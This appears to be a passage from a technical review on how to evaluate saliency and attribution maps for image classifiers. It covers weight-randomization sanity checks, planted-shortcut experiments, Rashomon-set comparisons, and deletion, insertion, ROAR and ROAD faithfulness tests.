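The argument that every separate explanation errs somewhere is weaker against statements of limited scope. For example, one run can establish that "covering this wing with grey lowers the goldfinch logit by 3" is exactly true of the classifier. Jacovi and Goldberg reply that faithfulness comes in degrees. This also helps where someone has measured the degree for the kind of image at hand, but the explanation of a particular patient's scan may still be wrong.

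Perfect faithfulness is easy to achieve. Günther and colleagues show this with a deliberately trivial example in which the "explanation" of an output is the output itself, which is always correct but teaches nothing. Their results therefore shift Rudin's dilemma from whether an explanation is faithful to whether it is informative, since a small true statement about one photograph may not show how the classifier treats the next one. They conjecture that any function with useful local explanations at every point must already be simple.

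That would support Rudin's advice to build simpler classifiers, at least where doing so doesn't reduce accuracy. It does not help someone who has to examine a complicated classifier already in use. They would find a narrow claim that they can confirm by running the classifier a few more times more useful than an unchecked map that looks complete.

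## Controlled experiments on classifiers whose behaviour is known

The impossibility proofs concern only the worst case. Experiments can show how often the maps of ordinary trained classifiers mislead, provided the experimenter already knows something about the classifier. Some experimenters erase what a classifier has learned and see whether its maps change. Others plant a feature, such as a watermark, in the training images so that they know what the classifier relies on. More recent studies compare the explanations of many classifiers that are about equally accurate.

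### Resetting the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared a trained classifier's maps with those of copies in which they had replaced learned weights with random numbers. With Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, they randomized 17 blocks of layers one after another, starting at the logits, until no learned weights were left. They recomputed the maps after each block. They also randomized single layers while keeping the learned weights in all the others. A map that stays the same throughout can't help anyone find faults in what the classifier learned.

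The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed this test because their maps changed. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps hardly changed, however many layers were random. This agrees with Nie and colleagues' proof that guided backpropagation roughly reproduces the photograph even for an untrained network.

For a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the maps from integrated gradients and gradient times input still showed the bird's outline after Adebayo and colleagues had randomized several blocks of the network. The pixels' ranking by absolute attribution also stayed similar. But when they kept the plus and minus signs, the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as they randomized the top layers.

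Both methods multiply gradients by the pixel's value or by its distance from a baseline, and a strip of four pixels is enough to show the effect. Suppose the strip crosses a white stroke on a black background, so the pixel values are (0, 1, 1, 0):

| Network | Gradients | Gradient times input | Same, without signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | (2, −1, 3, 1) | (0, −1, 3, 0) | (0, 1, 3, 0) |
| Random | (−2, 3, −1, −2) | (0, 3, −1, 0) | (0, 3, 1, 0) |

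Without signs, both maps show the stroke. With signs, they disagree about which half of it supports the class.

According to *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022), Sundararajan and Taly, two of the inventors of integrated gradients, replied that the method passes the randomization test if one keeps the signs of its values. *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) instead left out the multiplication by the input. The maps of an Inception network then looked random from the third randomized layer on, and were about half as similar to the original map as those of the usual version. On a text classifier, both versions changed as soon as the weights did, because the module adds up many positive and negative values for each word, which leaves little trace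 of the input.

Kokhlikyan and colleagues advise users to compare maps with and without the multiplication. This shows how much of a map's structure comes from the photograph, but the two maps measure different things. Without the multiplication, the attributions no longer add up to the change in the score, and a pixel identical to the baseline can receive attribution. The outline of the bird comes partly from measuring contributions relative to a baseline, and it misleads readers who take it as a sign that the network recognised the bird.

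### Shuffled labels and edge detectors

Adebayo and colleagues also randomly shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks on them to more than 95% training accuracy. The networks could reach this only by memorising the images, and on test images they did no better than guessing. Such a network has learned nothing about what a zero, for example, looks like, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the real labels.

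The gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation maps also changed visibly, but they still gave positive attributions to most of the digit, so a reader could easily have accepted them. In the integrated gradients and gradient times input maps, many attributions changed sign, but the shape of the digit remained.

An edge detector marks places where the brightness of an image changes sharply, without using a classifier. Adebayo and colleagues found its output strikingly similar to some saliency maps, above all those of guided backpropagation. Because the edges often coincide with the object that the label names, a person who expects to see a bird will find it in the edge detector's output as well as in the saliency map.

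"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" traces the resemblance between saliency maps and the output of edge detectors to the convolutions, using a network with a single 3 × 3 filter, a ReLU and a sum over all positions. In this network, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine surrounding filter positions are active. Across a smooth patch of sky, the pattern of active positions is constant, so the gradient is too. At the edge of a wing, the pattern changes, so the edge appears on the map even if the filter is untrained. The paper suggests, without proving it, that something similar happens in deeper networks.

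### Does failing the test condemn a method?

A saliency map can also stay the same after a network is randomised because the correct map has not changed. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that an image of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit. A trained network should therefore respond to the digit, and a random one may well do so too. Similar maps would then be little evidence about the explanation method. ImageNet photographs, which often show one centred object, may have the same problem.

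One set of experiments used tasks in which a trained network should ignore part of the image. In one task, each image showed a digit with an added rectangle, an added circle or no added shape. One network was trained to name the added shape and another to name the digit, each to 99% accuracy. For the same image, both guided backpropagation and the plain gradient marked the shape for the first network and the digit for the second.

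Another task paired small ImageNet pictures, one from each of two groups of five classes, such as an espresso and a baboon. The correct label was always the class of the picture from the first group. Yona and Greenfeld fine-tuned a ResNet-18 to about 77% accuracy on this task. The guided backpropagation maps they show for the fine-tuned network mark only the espresso, while those for a random network and for the network before fine-tuning mark both pictures.

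So guided backpropagation depends on training. This is consistent with the evidence that its maps depend little on the class they are meant to explain. In the paired pictures, the baboon is irrelevant to all five labels, so a map that showed whatever mattered to any class would also leave it blank. These tasks test whether a method can separate what a network uses from what it doesn't, but not whether it can separate the evidence for one class from that for another.

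Binder and colleagues, several of whom helped to invent LRP, raise different objections. LRP does poorly on the randomization test, but both it and guided backpropagation beat the gradient and integrated gradients on a test that blurs the highest-ranked patches and measures the fall in the classifier's output.

Part of the discrepancy comes from how researchers measure change. A common index, structural similarity (SSIM), contains the factor

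$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C_2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C_2}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of two maps within a small patch, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C_2$ is a small constant. If both maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero and the factor is close to zero, so the index reports a large change. A method that drew random dots would get an excellent result. Gradients in ReLU networks behave much like noise, so the gradient's good result may owe something to its speckle. Grad-CAM's maps are smooth, and on Inception v3 its SSIM values in the original experiment were close to those of guided backpropagation, at the high end, even though it counts as having passed.

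The randomization also leaves more of the network intact than one might expect. Binder and colleagues kept the lower layers of VGG-16 and randomized the rest. If the lower layers do not respond to part of an image, such as a stretch of lake, no layer above them can respond to it, so a faithful map should leave that part blank both before and after randomization. Strong signals also tend to persist through the randomized layers. Suppose a unit with random weights receives equal numbers of strong and weak activations, and the strong ones are at least ten times as large. By their theorem, if the strong activations add a positive amount to the unit's input, the chance that the weak ones add at least as much is at most about 3%.

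ResNets have skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. When Binder and colleagues randomized one late layer of a ResNet-34, the logits remained strongly correlated with the originals, so an explanation map that changed completely would have been wrong.

These arguments explain why a good map may change only partly when the top layers are randomised. They explain less well why guided backpropagation's maps hardly changed even after Adebayo and colleagues had randomised every layer of Inception v3.

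Binder and colleagues suggest repairs such as measuring change only at pixels that the untouched layers respond to, or subtracting whatever passes through the copying connections. They concede that such repairs are hard to define formally or depend on the architecture, so the test would lose its generality. They mainly recommend using the test only to check whether the maps respond to the weights at all, and not to rank methods that pass.

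Researchers still use it this way. *AgroVisNet* (2026), which presents a small network for recognising crop diseases, includes a check that its maps depend on the learned weights and are not just the output of an edge detector. Running the check on one's own classifier is better than citing an earlier pass, because the result depends on the task.

Passing the test proves very little by itself. A module could use the classifier's weights to seed a random number generator and output the resulting noise as its maps. These maps would change completely whenever a weight changed, so the module would pass every version of the test, but they would contain no usable information about which pixels affected the logit. To check whether a map marks the right pixels, an experimenter needs to know which pixels the classifier uses.

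### Planting the answer

An experiment with a planted feature usually goes like this:

1. Add a feature, such as a small mark, to the training images so that it predicts the label.
2. Train a classifier and test it on images where the mark no longer predicts the label. If accuracy falls, the classifier relied on the mark.
3. Check whether the explanation module highlights the mark.
4. Repeat the check with a classifier that had no reason to rely on it.

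Benchmarks have used this idea since at least 2019, when Yang and Kim released BAM. They pasted objects onto photographs of scenes and trained one classifier to name the object and another to name the scene. The pasted object should matter less to the scene classifier, so a good map should give it less importance for that classifier. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2022), Yilun Zhou and colleagues altered both images and labels so that a classifier had to use the alteration to do well. Hesse and colleagues introduced FunnyBirds, a set of computer-generated birds, in 2023. Researchers can remove a beak or a wing cleanly and compare the effect on the classifier with the importance an explanation gives that part.

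Two further studies led by Adebayo tested whether explanations help people find faults. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), the methods could reveal that a classifier relied on a planted background, but could not conclusively identify mislabelled training images. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) found that explanations were ineffective for detecting shortcuts the user doesn't suspect, particularly ones that are hard to see, such as a slight background blur. Attribution maps also sometimes indicated a shortcut in classifiers that didn't rely on one.

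### A watermark that matters and one that does not

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, investigated such false alarms with three versions of a training set. They used 4,800 photographs each of cats and dogs. In the first version, a translucent watermark covered part of the image in 80% of the dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs. In the second, the watermark appeared on half of the photographs of each animal, so its presence was unrelated to the label. The third had no watermarks.

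They trained 25 networks on each version and tested them on all three kinds of image. The scores below are AUROC values in percent, meaning the chance that a network ranks a random dog photograph above a random cat photograph as more likely to be a dog:

| Training images | Tested with watermark mostly on dogs | Tested with watermark on half of each | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
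| Watermark mostly on dogs | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| Watermark on half of each | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| No watermarks | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

The networks in the top row used the watermark as a shortcut, since their score fell by 13 points when the watermark stopped being informative. Those in the middle row did about equally well on all three kinds of image.

Clark and colleagues then computed maps with deconvolution, integrated gradients, Gradient SHAP (a relative of integrated gradients that uses several baselines) and two versions of LRP. For each map, they divided the average attribution in the watermarked area by the average over the whole image. This ratio was around 2 when the watermark was present, whichever training set the network was trained on, and around 1 when it was absent. An edge detector and the raw brightness of the image gave a similar pattern.

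Whether the test image contained the watermark accounted for 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method. In a comparison limited to networks that had learned the shortcut and those for which the watermark was uninformative, the difference in training accounted for 2% to 3%. The shortcut networks gave the watermark slightly more attribution on average, but the difference is far too small for a reader to recognise a shortcut from one map. The highest ratios came from networks that had never seen a watermark in training.

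Another version of the experiment reversed the brightness code, so that black became 1 and white became 0. The pictures contained the same information, and the networks classified them about as well. But Gradient SHAP and one version of LRP now gave the watermarked area less attribution than the same area without the watermark. Integrated gradients did too, for the networks that had seen watermarks in training. One would expect this from multiplying by pixel values, because a translucent white mark moves pixels away from zero under the usual code and towards zero under the reversed one.

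Brightness, a shortcut that covers the whole image, led to the same problem. Clark and colleagues darkened half of 15,000 animal photographs and brightened half of 15,000 vehicle photographs. Networks trained on these images scored 96.8 when brightness still predicted the class and 64.3 when it did not. With every method except deconvolution, the share of attribution that went to lightness, as opposed to hue and saturation, depended mainly on the test image's brightness and hardly on whether the network had learned to use brightness.

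They conclude that attributions primarily reflect the test image and are largely independent of the classifier, which goes somewhat further than the experiment supports. They took the absolute value of every attribution, and the randomization tests had already shown that doing this removes much of integrated gradients' dependence on the weights. In a network that has learned the shortcut, the watermark should count towards "dog", and a signed map might show this. They also didn't test Grad-CAM, occlusion or LIME.

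A watermark that doesn't predict the label can still affect the output. The networks trained without watermarks scored 89.8 on clean images but 87.1 when half the images had one, so a faithful map might rightly give the unfamiliar mark some attribution. The networks trained with it equally often on cats and dogs are a better control, though even they may have to compensate for the part of the image it covers. Adding the watermark to a photograph and recording the change in the logit would show how much it affects each network.

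Even so, the experiment shows why the fourth step of the design is necessary. A map that highlights a planted mark is convincing only if it doesn't highlight the mark when the classifier ignores it. The same caution applies to a test that Mehrotra and colleagues ran on H-Sets, their method for finding sets of interacting pixels. They used DecoyMNIST, a set of digits with a misleading patch added. H-Sets marked the patch instead of the digit, although its segmentation step might have favoured the digit. This shows that segmentation doesn't force the map onto recognisable objects, but not what the map would look like for a classifier that ignored the patch.

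Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, also study planted patches, but their module traces a prediction back to specific regions of specific training images. They report that it revealed patch shortcuts that conventional attribution methods missed. If the same small patch appears in many training images of one class, a reader can also see why the classifier came to rely on it, which a heatmap over a single test image cannot show.

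### Training a classifier with its own explanations

If maps reliably showed what a classifier uses, one could correct a classifier by correcting its maps. Explanation-guided training tries this by minimising

$$\mathcal L_{\text{pred}}\big(f(X),Y\big)+\lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{exp}}\big(\xi(f,X,Y),\tilde E\big)$$

The first term is the usual penalty for wrong labels. In the second, $\xi$ produces an attribution map for the classifier $f$, and the penalty grows as the map departs from $\tilde E$, the region a person considers relevant. Training this way directly tests the link between the maps and the classifier's behaviour.

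The clothing pictures of Dembinsky and colleagues came with three kinds of planted shortcut: the coloured square described earlier, a type of background for each type of clothing, and a colour cast over the whole picture. To find out what a network relied on without consulting any map, they tested it on pictures that contained only the clothing and on others that contained only the shortcut. They then subtracted one accuracy from the other:

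$$\Phi=A_{\text{clothing}}-A_{\text{shortcut}}$$

A network that identifies 80% of items from the clothing alone and 30% from the shortcut alone has a $\Phi$ of 50 points. A negative value means that the shortcut predicts the network's answer better than the clothing does.

Penalties on the maps moved attributions onto the clothing but changed $\Phi$ only weakly and inconsistently. The improvement was greatest in maps from the same family as the plain gradient, which the training used. Occlusion, LIME and SHAP maps of the same networks improved less, and less consistently. If the networks had switched to using the clothing, one would expect every reasonable method to show it.

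Training on pictures with the surroundings masked out changed $\Phi$ much more when the shortcut was a square or a background. It had little effect when the shortcut was a colour cast, because the clothing, which was not masked, had the same tint.

The faithfulness scores, which measure whether altering the highest-ranked pixels changes the output most, followed neither pattern. When the link between background and label was strongest, masking made the ResNet-18 more accurate on pictures with random backgrounds and raised its $\Phi$, but the faithfulness score fell for all six explanation methods. A better classifier can therefore be harder to explain. A saliency map can also change a great deal while the classifier's prediction stays the same. For this reason, Dembinsky and colleagues argue that agreement with human annotations becomes a poor measure once training optimises it.

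### Telling equally accurate classifiers apart

Classifiers that perform about equally well on a task, known as a Rashomon set, can work in different ways. Explanations seem a natural way to tell them apart, but to do so, the explanations have to differ when the models work differently and stay the same when they don't.

Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) show in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* that many tests of explanations reward those that fail to distinguish between models. They criticise the common practice of counting an image explanation as good if it marks the "correct" region, whether or not the model used that region. For example, two classifiers might recognise goldfinches equally well, one by the wing and the other by the head. A test that compares both explanation maps with the same outline of the bird favours modules that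 give the same map for both classifiers.

One worked example is a linear model with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 for two inputs. Another model with similar predictions has weights of 0.5 and 0.3. Several standard measures check only the order and signs of the attributions, so they would give any explanation the same score for both models, although the first input is 2.3 times as important as the second in one model and 1.7 times as important in the other.

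*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026) examines how much the maps of equally accurate image classifiers differ. The researchers trained sets of 100 small ResNets on clothing images and on CIFAR-10, which contains ten kinds of object. The networks in each set differed only in random aspects of training, such as the starting weights or the order of the images. On the clothing images, every set had an average accuracy between 92.7% and 93.1%, with a standard deviation of at most 0.3 percentage points.

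For pairs of networks that gave an image the same label, they computed the share of the $k$ highest-ranked pixels that the two maps had in common:

$$S_k=\frac{|I_k(\text{map}_1)\cap I_k(\text{map}_2)|}{k}$$

Two unrelated maps would on average share 5% of their top 5% of pixels and 25% of their top 25%, so the same overlap can indicate different levels of agreement for different $k$. Apicella and colleagues used the gradient, integrated gradients, occlusion and LRP, and concluded that networks with similar accuracy may rely on different features, but they caution that a low overlap is not conclusive evidence that two networks work differently. A larger Rashomon set didn't necessarily mean less agreement between maps.

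Larger differences in network design seem to affect explanation maps more. In *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) used six pretrained image networks to predict how authentic people would find AI-generated pictures. They froze each network and trained a small network on its features ten times. Two of the best, DenseNet161 and Barlow Twins, predicted the ratings about equally well, with correlations of 0.63 and 0.62. Maps from repeated runs on the same pretrained network were typically similar, but maps from different networks generally agreed only weakly.

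The maps within a network are similar partly because all ten versions used the same frozen features. The weak agreement between networks has at least two possible causes: the networks may use different parts of a picture, or the explanation methods may behave differently on different architectures. In either case, the maps can't show which parts people used, and Re Depaolini and Hasson conclude that they are weak evidence about human judgement.

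One way to separate these causes is to check whether the models' responses differ as their explanations suggest. Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, did this for models that predict house prices and wine quality from tables of numbers. They found cases where the most important input differed between two models' explanations, then changed both inputs. Each model should be more sensitive to the input ranked highest in its own explanation.

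SHAP gave the two models different top inputs in about 10% of comparisons for houses and 12% for wine. Each model was more sensitive to its own top input in only 24% of these cases for houses and 34% for wine. The expected rate would be 25% if sensitivity were unrelated to the explanations and each model had an even chance of meeting this condition. LIME gave nearly all models the same top input, so it hardly distinguished them.

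Spieker and colleagues suspect that many differences between explanations are artifacts of the explanation method. For SHAP, the differences may have another cause. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that SHAP values need not predict the effect of a small change, so they can be correct by their own definition and still fail this test. Even then, they would mislead someone who uses them to predict how two models will react to a change.

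All these comparisons are limited because nobody knows how the models in the set actually differ. Yona and Greenfeld's networks, which classified either the digit or the added shape, avoid this problem because the experimenters decided what each should use. A similar experiment could plant two shortcuts in the same task, train equally accurate classifiers, some on each shortcut, and test whether the maps show which shortcut each network learned.

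### From planted shortcuts to natural ones

A planted shortcut is usually small, sharp-edged and fixed in place, and the experimenter knows what it is. Natural shortcuts can be faint, spread over the whole image, or mixed with features that really belong to the class. Dembinsky and colleagues acknowledge that their images simplify such cases, and leave to future work whether the results hold for natural shortcuts, especially in medical images.

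A saliency map can locate a shortcut only if the shortcut occupies a particular part of the image, which a colour cast does not. A heatmap that covers a red digit also looks the same whether the classifier relies on the digit's shape or its colour. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) leaves two datasets out of its comparison of Grad-CAM maps for this reason, since the shortcut is the colour of a digit in one and the identity of a digit in the other.

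The same work offers more encouraging examples with shortcuts that have a location in the image. It sorts images into groups, some of which are easy to classify with a shortcut. For skin photographs in an easy group of harmless lesions, Grad-CAM marked the coloured ring around the lesion and left the lesion mostly unmarked. In the hard groups, it marked the lesion. Such rings occur in real clinical photographs, so this example is closer to practice than a coloured square on a picture of a coat. But the work used the maps as evidence that the classifier relied on different features in different groups, so the comparison can't also test whether the maps are right. It also shows only five images per group.

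An explanation method's failures on planted shortcuts probably generalise better than its successes. Clark and colleagues had matched sets of networks and knew exactly where the watermark was, yet the maps barely distinguished the networks that relied on it from those that didn't. Someone examining a single classifier has neither advantage. A success with a bright patch is only weak evidence that the method would reveal reliance on a faint change in texture.

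An engineer who suspects that a classifier uses a particular natural shortcut can test this by planting the shortcut in other images. For the skin classifier, the engineer would copy the coloured rings onto lesion photographs that lack them and record how the logits change, using a plain ring of similar size and contrast as a control. If only the coloured rings raise the logit for "harmless", the classifier responds to them, even if its maps don't highlight them.

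## Tests that remove or restore the highlighted pixels

Researchers often test a map by removing the pixels it ranks highest and measuring how far the classifier's class probability falls. They use this test because, unless an experimenter has planted a shortcut, nobody knows which pixels a good map should highlight. The scores given earlier for MorphoSHAP and AHA come from tests of this kind.

### Deletion and insertion curves

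Petsiuk and colleagues introduced the deletion and insertion scores together with RISE, as an alternative to comparing maps with objects that people had outlined. The deletion score depends only on the classifier's responses:

1. Rank the pixels by attribution, run the classifier on the whole photograph and record the probability of the predicted class.
2. Set the highest-ranked pixels that remain to a constant value, such as black, and run the classifier again.
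3. Repeat until no pixels are left.
4. Plot the probability against the share of pixels removed, and compute the area under the curve. A small area is good.

The insertion score starts from a blurred copy and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so a large area is good.

Suppose a photograph has four quarters, A to D, and one map ranks them in that order while another ranks them in reverse:

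| Order of removal | 0% removed | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.325 |
| D, C, B, A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.675 |

Joining the points with straight lines gives the area. For the top row it is

$$0.25\left(\tfrac{0.9}{2}+0.5+0.2+0.1+\tfrac{0.1}{2}\right)=0.325$$

The table also contains the insertion scores. Removing D and then C produces the same image as restoring A and then B to an empty one, with only A and B visible. If both tests use the same baseline, the map that ranks A first has a deletion score of 0.325 and an insertion score of 0.675.

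Petsiuk and colleagues used different baselines for the two tests. They chose blur for insertion because sharp-edged pieces on a plain background can add false evidence, such as an oval piece that might look like a balloon. For ResNet-50, RISE scored 0.108 on deletion and 0.727 on insertion, compared with 0.123 and 0.677 for Grad-CAM.

Scores from different papers are hard to compare. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) notes that some studies stop after changing 3.6%, 30% or 50% of the pixels. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) removes the lowest-ranked pixels first, so a higher "deletion" score is better. The area under the curve also depends on the classifier's initial confidence. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) removes most of a vision transformer's weights. For some of the pruned networks, the maps' insertion advantage over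 a random order rose, but the same insertion areas fell when divided by the starting probability.

### Lost evidence or a strange image

The main objection to these tests is that the probability may fall because the altered image is out of distribution, regardless of how much evidence it still contains. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with a constant value, and ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on the altered images reached 63.53%, so the remaining pixels still contained most of the information needed for the task, though the original network could not use it.

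In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out patches in a photograph of a flatworm. ResNet-50 labelled it "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which patches were missing, and seemed to be classifying the pattern of black squares. Across many photographs, its wrong answers were largely unrelated to the original class by the time a quarter of the image was black.

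Jain and colleagues then removed the patches that LIME ranked highest for ResNet-50. The model's predictions changed about as fast as when patches were removed in random order. The test may have been too crude to detect a good map, but the maps may also have been poor, because LIME itself hides parts of the image. When they repeated LIME with eight baseline colours, the ResNet-50 maps agreed with one another little more than random maps would.

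A random removal order is also a biased baseline. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), scattered holes in an image can disturb a classifier more than orderly ones. A map that marks one compact region may therefore score worse than a random order even if the region matters to the classifier.

### Retraining on the altered images

ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", is Hooker and colleagues' remedy:

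1. Compute a map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked share of the pixels in each image, such as 50%, with the average colour.
3. Train a new classifier from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Repeat for other shares. The lower the accuracy, the better the ranking.

The new classifier has seen altered images in training, so they are no longer out of distribution for it. On ImageNet, with 90% of the pixels removed, the accuracies were:

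| Ranking of the pixels | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|
| Random | 63.5% |
| Edge detector | 65.9% |
| Gradient | 66.8% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.2% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.4% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, from gradients | 11.1% |
| VarGrad, from gradients | 10.4% |

The three basic methods did worse than a random ordering of the pixels, and ordinary SmoothGrad did no better than random. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better. Both start from maps of several noisy copies of the photograph, but SmoothGrad-Squared squares the maps before averaging them, while VarGrad takes their variance.

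ROAR takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues made 540 altered datasets, including those for a companion test that keeps the highest-ranked pixels, and trained five networks on each. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) limited ROAR to the small images of CIFAR-10 because of the computation required.

A more basic problem is that the retrained network is not the classifier that the maps explain. *GANMEX* (2020) observes that ROAR tests whether a method finds the key features of the dataset more than whether it explains the original classifier. Suppose a classifier recognises dogs only by a watermark, and a faithful map marks the watermark. Once the watermark is removed, a new network can learn to recognise the dogs themselves and may be just as accurate, in which case ROAR would give the faithful map a poor score.

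Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network differs from the original, but argue that if accuracy falls after retraining, the removed pixels very likely informed the original network too. If accuracy doesn't fall, those pixels may have been useless, or other pixels may have contained the same information. In the second case, they expect accuracy to drop suddenly once enough pixels are removed. But a fall in accuracy shows only that the removed pixels help to predict the label, and the original network may not have used them.

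Hooker and colleagues used artificial data to show the difference retraining makes. Each example has 16 features that share a strong source of noise, and only four of them also contain a faint signal of the label. The researchers removed the other 12 first, which they treat as the worst possible ranking. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it held until they started removing the four informative features. They conclude that the test without retraining was misleading.

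However, the original model probably used those 12 features. A linear model fitted to all 16 will generally give them weight because they help it subtract the shared noise, much as the classifier in the earlier example subtracted the sky's brightness. Removing them brings the noise back into the model's output, so its accuracy falls. A retrained model can cancel the noise with the remaining four features, so its accuracy stays steady. The fall therefore reflects what the original model depended on, while the steady accuracy after retraining shows that the task can be done without the 12 features.

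### Filling holes from neighbouring pixels

A retrained network can also learn from the shape of the removed regions, which can encode the class in the same way as the masks that EVAL-X detects in explainer networks. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) trained a network on CIFAR-10 using only the masks, without pixel values. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with about 85% for a network given the full images.

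They separate the contributions with an identity from information theory:

$$I(x';C)=I(C;x'\mid M)+I(C;M)-I(C;M\mid x')$$

Here $x'$ is the altered image, $C$ the class and $M$ the mask, and $I$ measures shared information. Suppose the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right, and a perfect map removes exactly the object. The remaining pixels contain no further information about the class, but the mask's position reveals it, providing one bit. If the hole is plainly visible, the last term is zero and the total is $0+1-0=1$ bit. The retrained network can then be right every time, so the perfect map gets the worst possible score. If the altered image doesn't reveal where the hole was, the last term is 1 and the total is zero, as it should be for a perfect map.

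Their test, ROAD ("remove and debias"), therefore tries to hide which pixels were removed. It sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with weights of 1/6 for the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for the diagonal ones. Where neighbours are missing too, it solves for all the missing values together. It then adds a little noise so that a network can't recognise the averages.

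On CIFAR-10, the neighbour-based fill made the results much more consistent. Eight attribution methods were ranked twice, once by removing the highest-ranked pixels first and once by removing the lowest-ranked first. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.01 with a fixed fill colour and 0.58 with the neighbour-based fill. Retraining also hardly changed the rankings with this fill, so ROAD skips it and tests the original classifier. Evaluating one method took 33 seconds with ROAD and 65 minutes with ROAR.

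Filling in removed pixels from their neighbours also has a drawback. Neighbouring pixels are so similar that the fill largely restores isolated pixels, but it turns a large hole into a smooth smear. The test therefore removes more of the picture when a map marks solid blocks than when it marks scattered pixels.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, tested this by blurring finished maps. A blur filter that uses only the map cannot add information about the classifier. Yet in 81 comparisons across three datasets, blurring improved the ROAR result 76 times and the ROAD result 78 times, though often only slightly. These results don't settle the matter, because smoothing a speckled map could make its pixel ranking more accurate without adding information.

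Their clearer experiment used random masks to remove half of each image in a set of bird photographs, either as scattered pixels or as one rectangle. Accuracy after retraining was 71% with scattered pixels and 28% with rectangles, although neither mask depended on a classifier. The shape of the removed area may also explain some of the large lead of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two methods seemed to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels spread over the image.

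### Leaving patches out of a transformer

Vision transformers can process an image without filling in the removed patches, so Jain and colleagues dropped those patches' tokens. A small transformer, ViT-S, kept its prediction for many photographs even when large parts were missing, and retraining it on incomplete images changed its behaviour little. Dropping tokens also let the test distinguish between maps. Removing the patches that LIME ranked highest for ViT-S changed ViT-S's predictions faster than removing random patches or those LIME ranked highest for ResNet-50.

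This method works only for transformers and only on whole patches. It also does not guarantee that the inputs resemble the model's training data, which is why Covert and colleagues trained surrogate models for ViT Shapley.

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, the breast MRI study of September 2026, compares attention masking with three kinds of fill on one classifier, a transformer that labels a scan as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. The classifier was right on 57% of the 116 test samples. A weak classifier can still have faithful maps, but the results may not carry over to stronger ones.

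The study tested seven methods. It removed patches in steps of 5% and computed the area under the curve of the classifier's confidence, so lower is better:

| Order of removal | Black | Darkest value in the image | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
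| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

Grad-CAM beat the random order by only 0.008 with black patches, where their 95% confidence intervals overlapped, but by 0.176 with attention masking. Grad-CAM's score barely changed between the two tests, so the lead grew almost entirely because the random order's score changed. The value used for black was far below any pixel value in the scans, and such patches seem to destroy the classifier's confidence wherever they are. HiResCAM did slightly worse than the random order with black patches but clearly better with attention masking.

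Which method scored best also depended on the protocol. Gradient-weighted rollout was narrowly ahead with black patches, and Grad-CAM with white patches or the darkest value. With attention masking, they tied on deletion and Grad-CAM led on insertion, 0.637 to 0.621. Over the first 30% of removals, gradient-weighted rollout had the better (lower) deletion score, 0.110 to 0.117. The choice of method might therefore depend on whether someone cares mainly about the brightest part of the heatmap or about the whole ranking.

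Raw attention and ordinary rollout produce one map for all classes, so they are at a disadvantage when the test follows the probability of a single class. For a fairer comparison, the study averaged each class-specific method's maps over the three classes. Grad-CAM's deletion score then worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, and gradient-weighted rollout's from 0.336 to 0.409. Raw attention from the last layer scored 0.407. This suggests that much of the class-specific methods' lead came from being given the class rather than from tracing the computation better.

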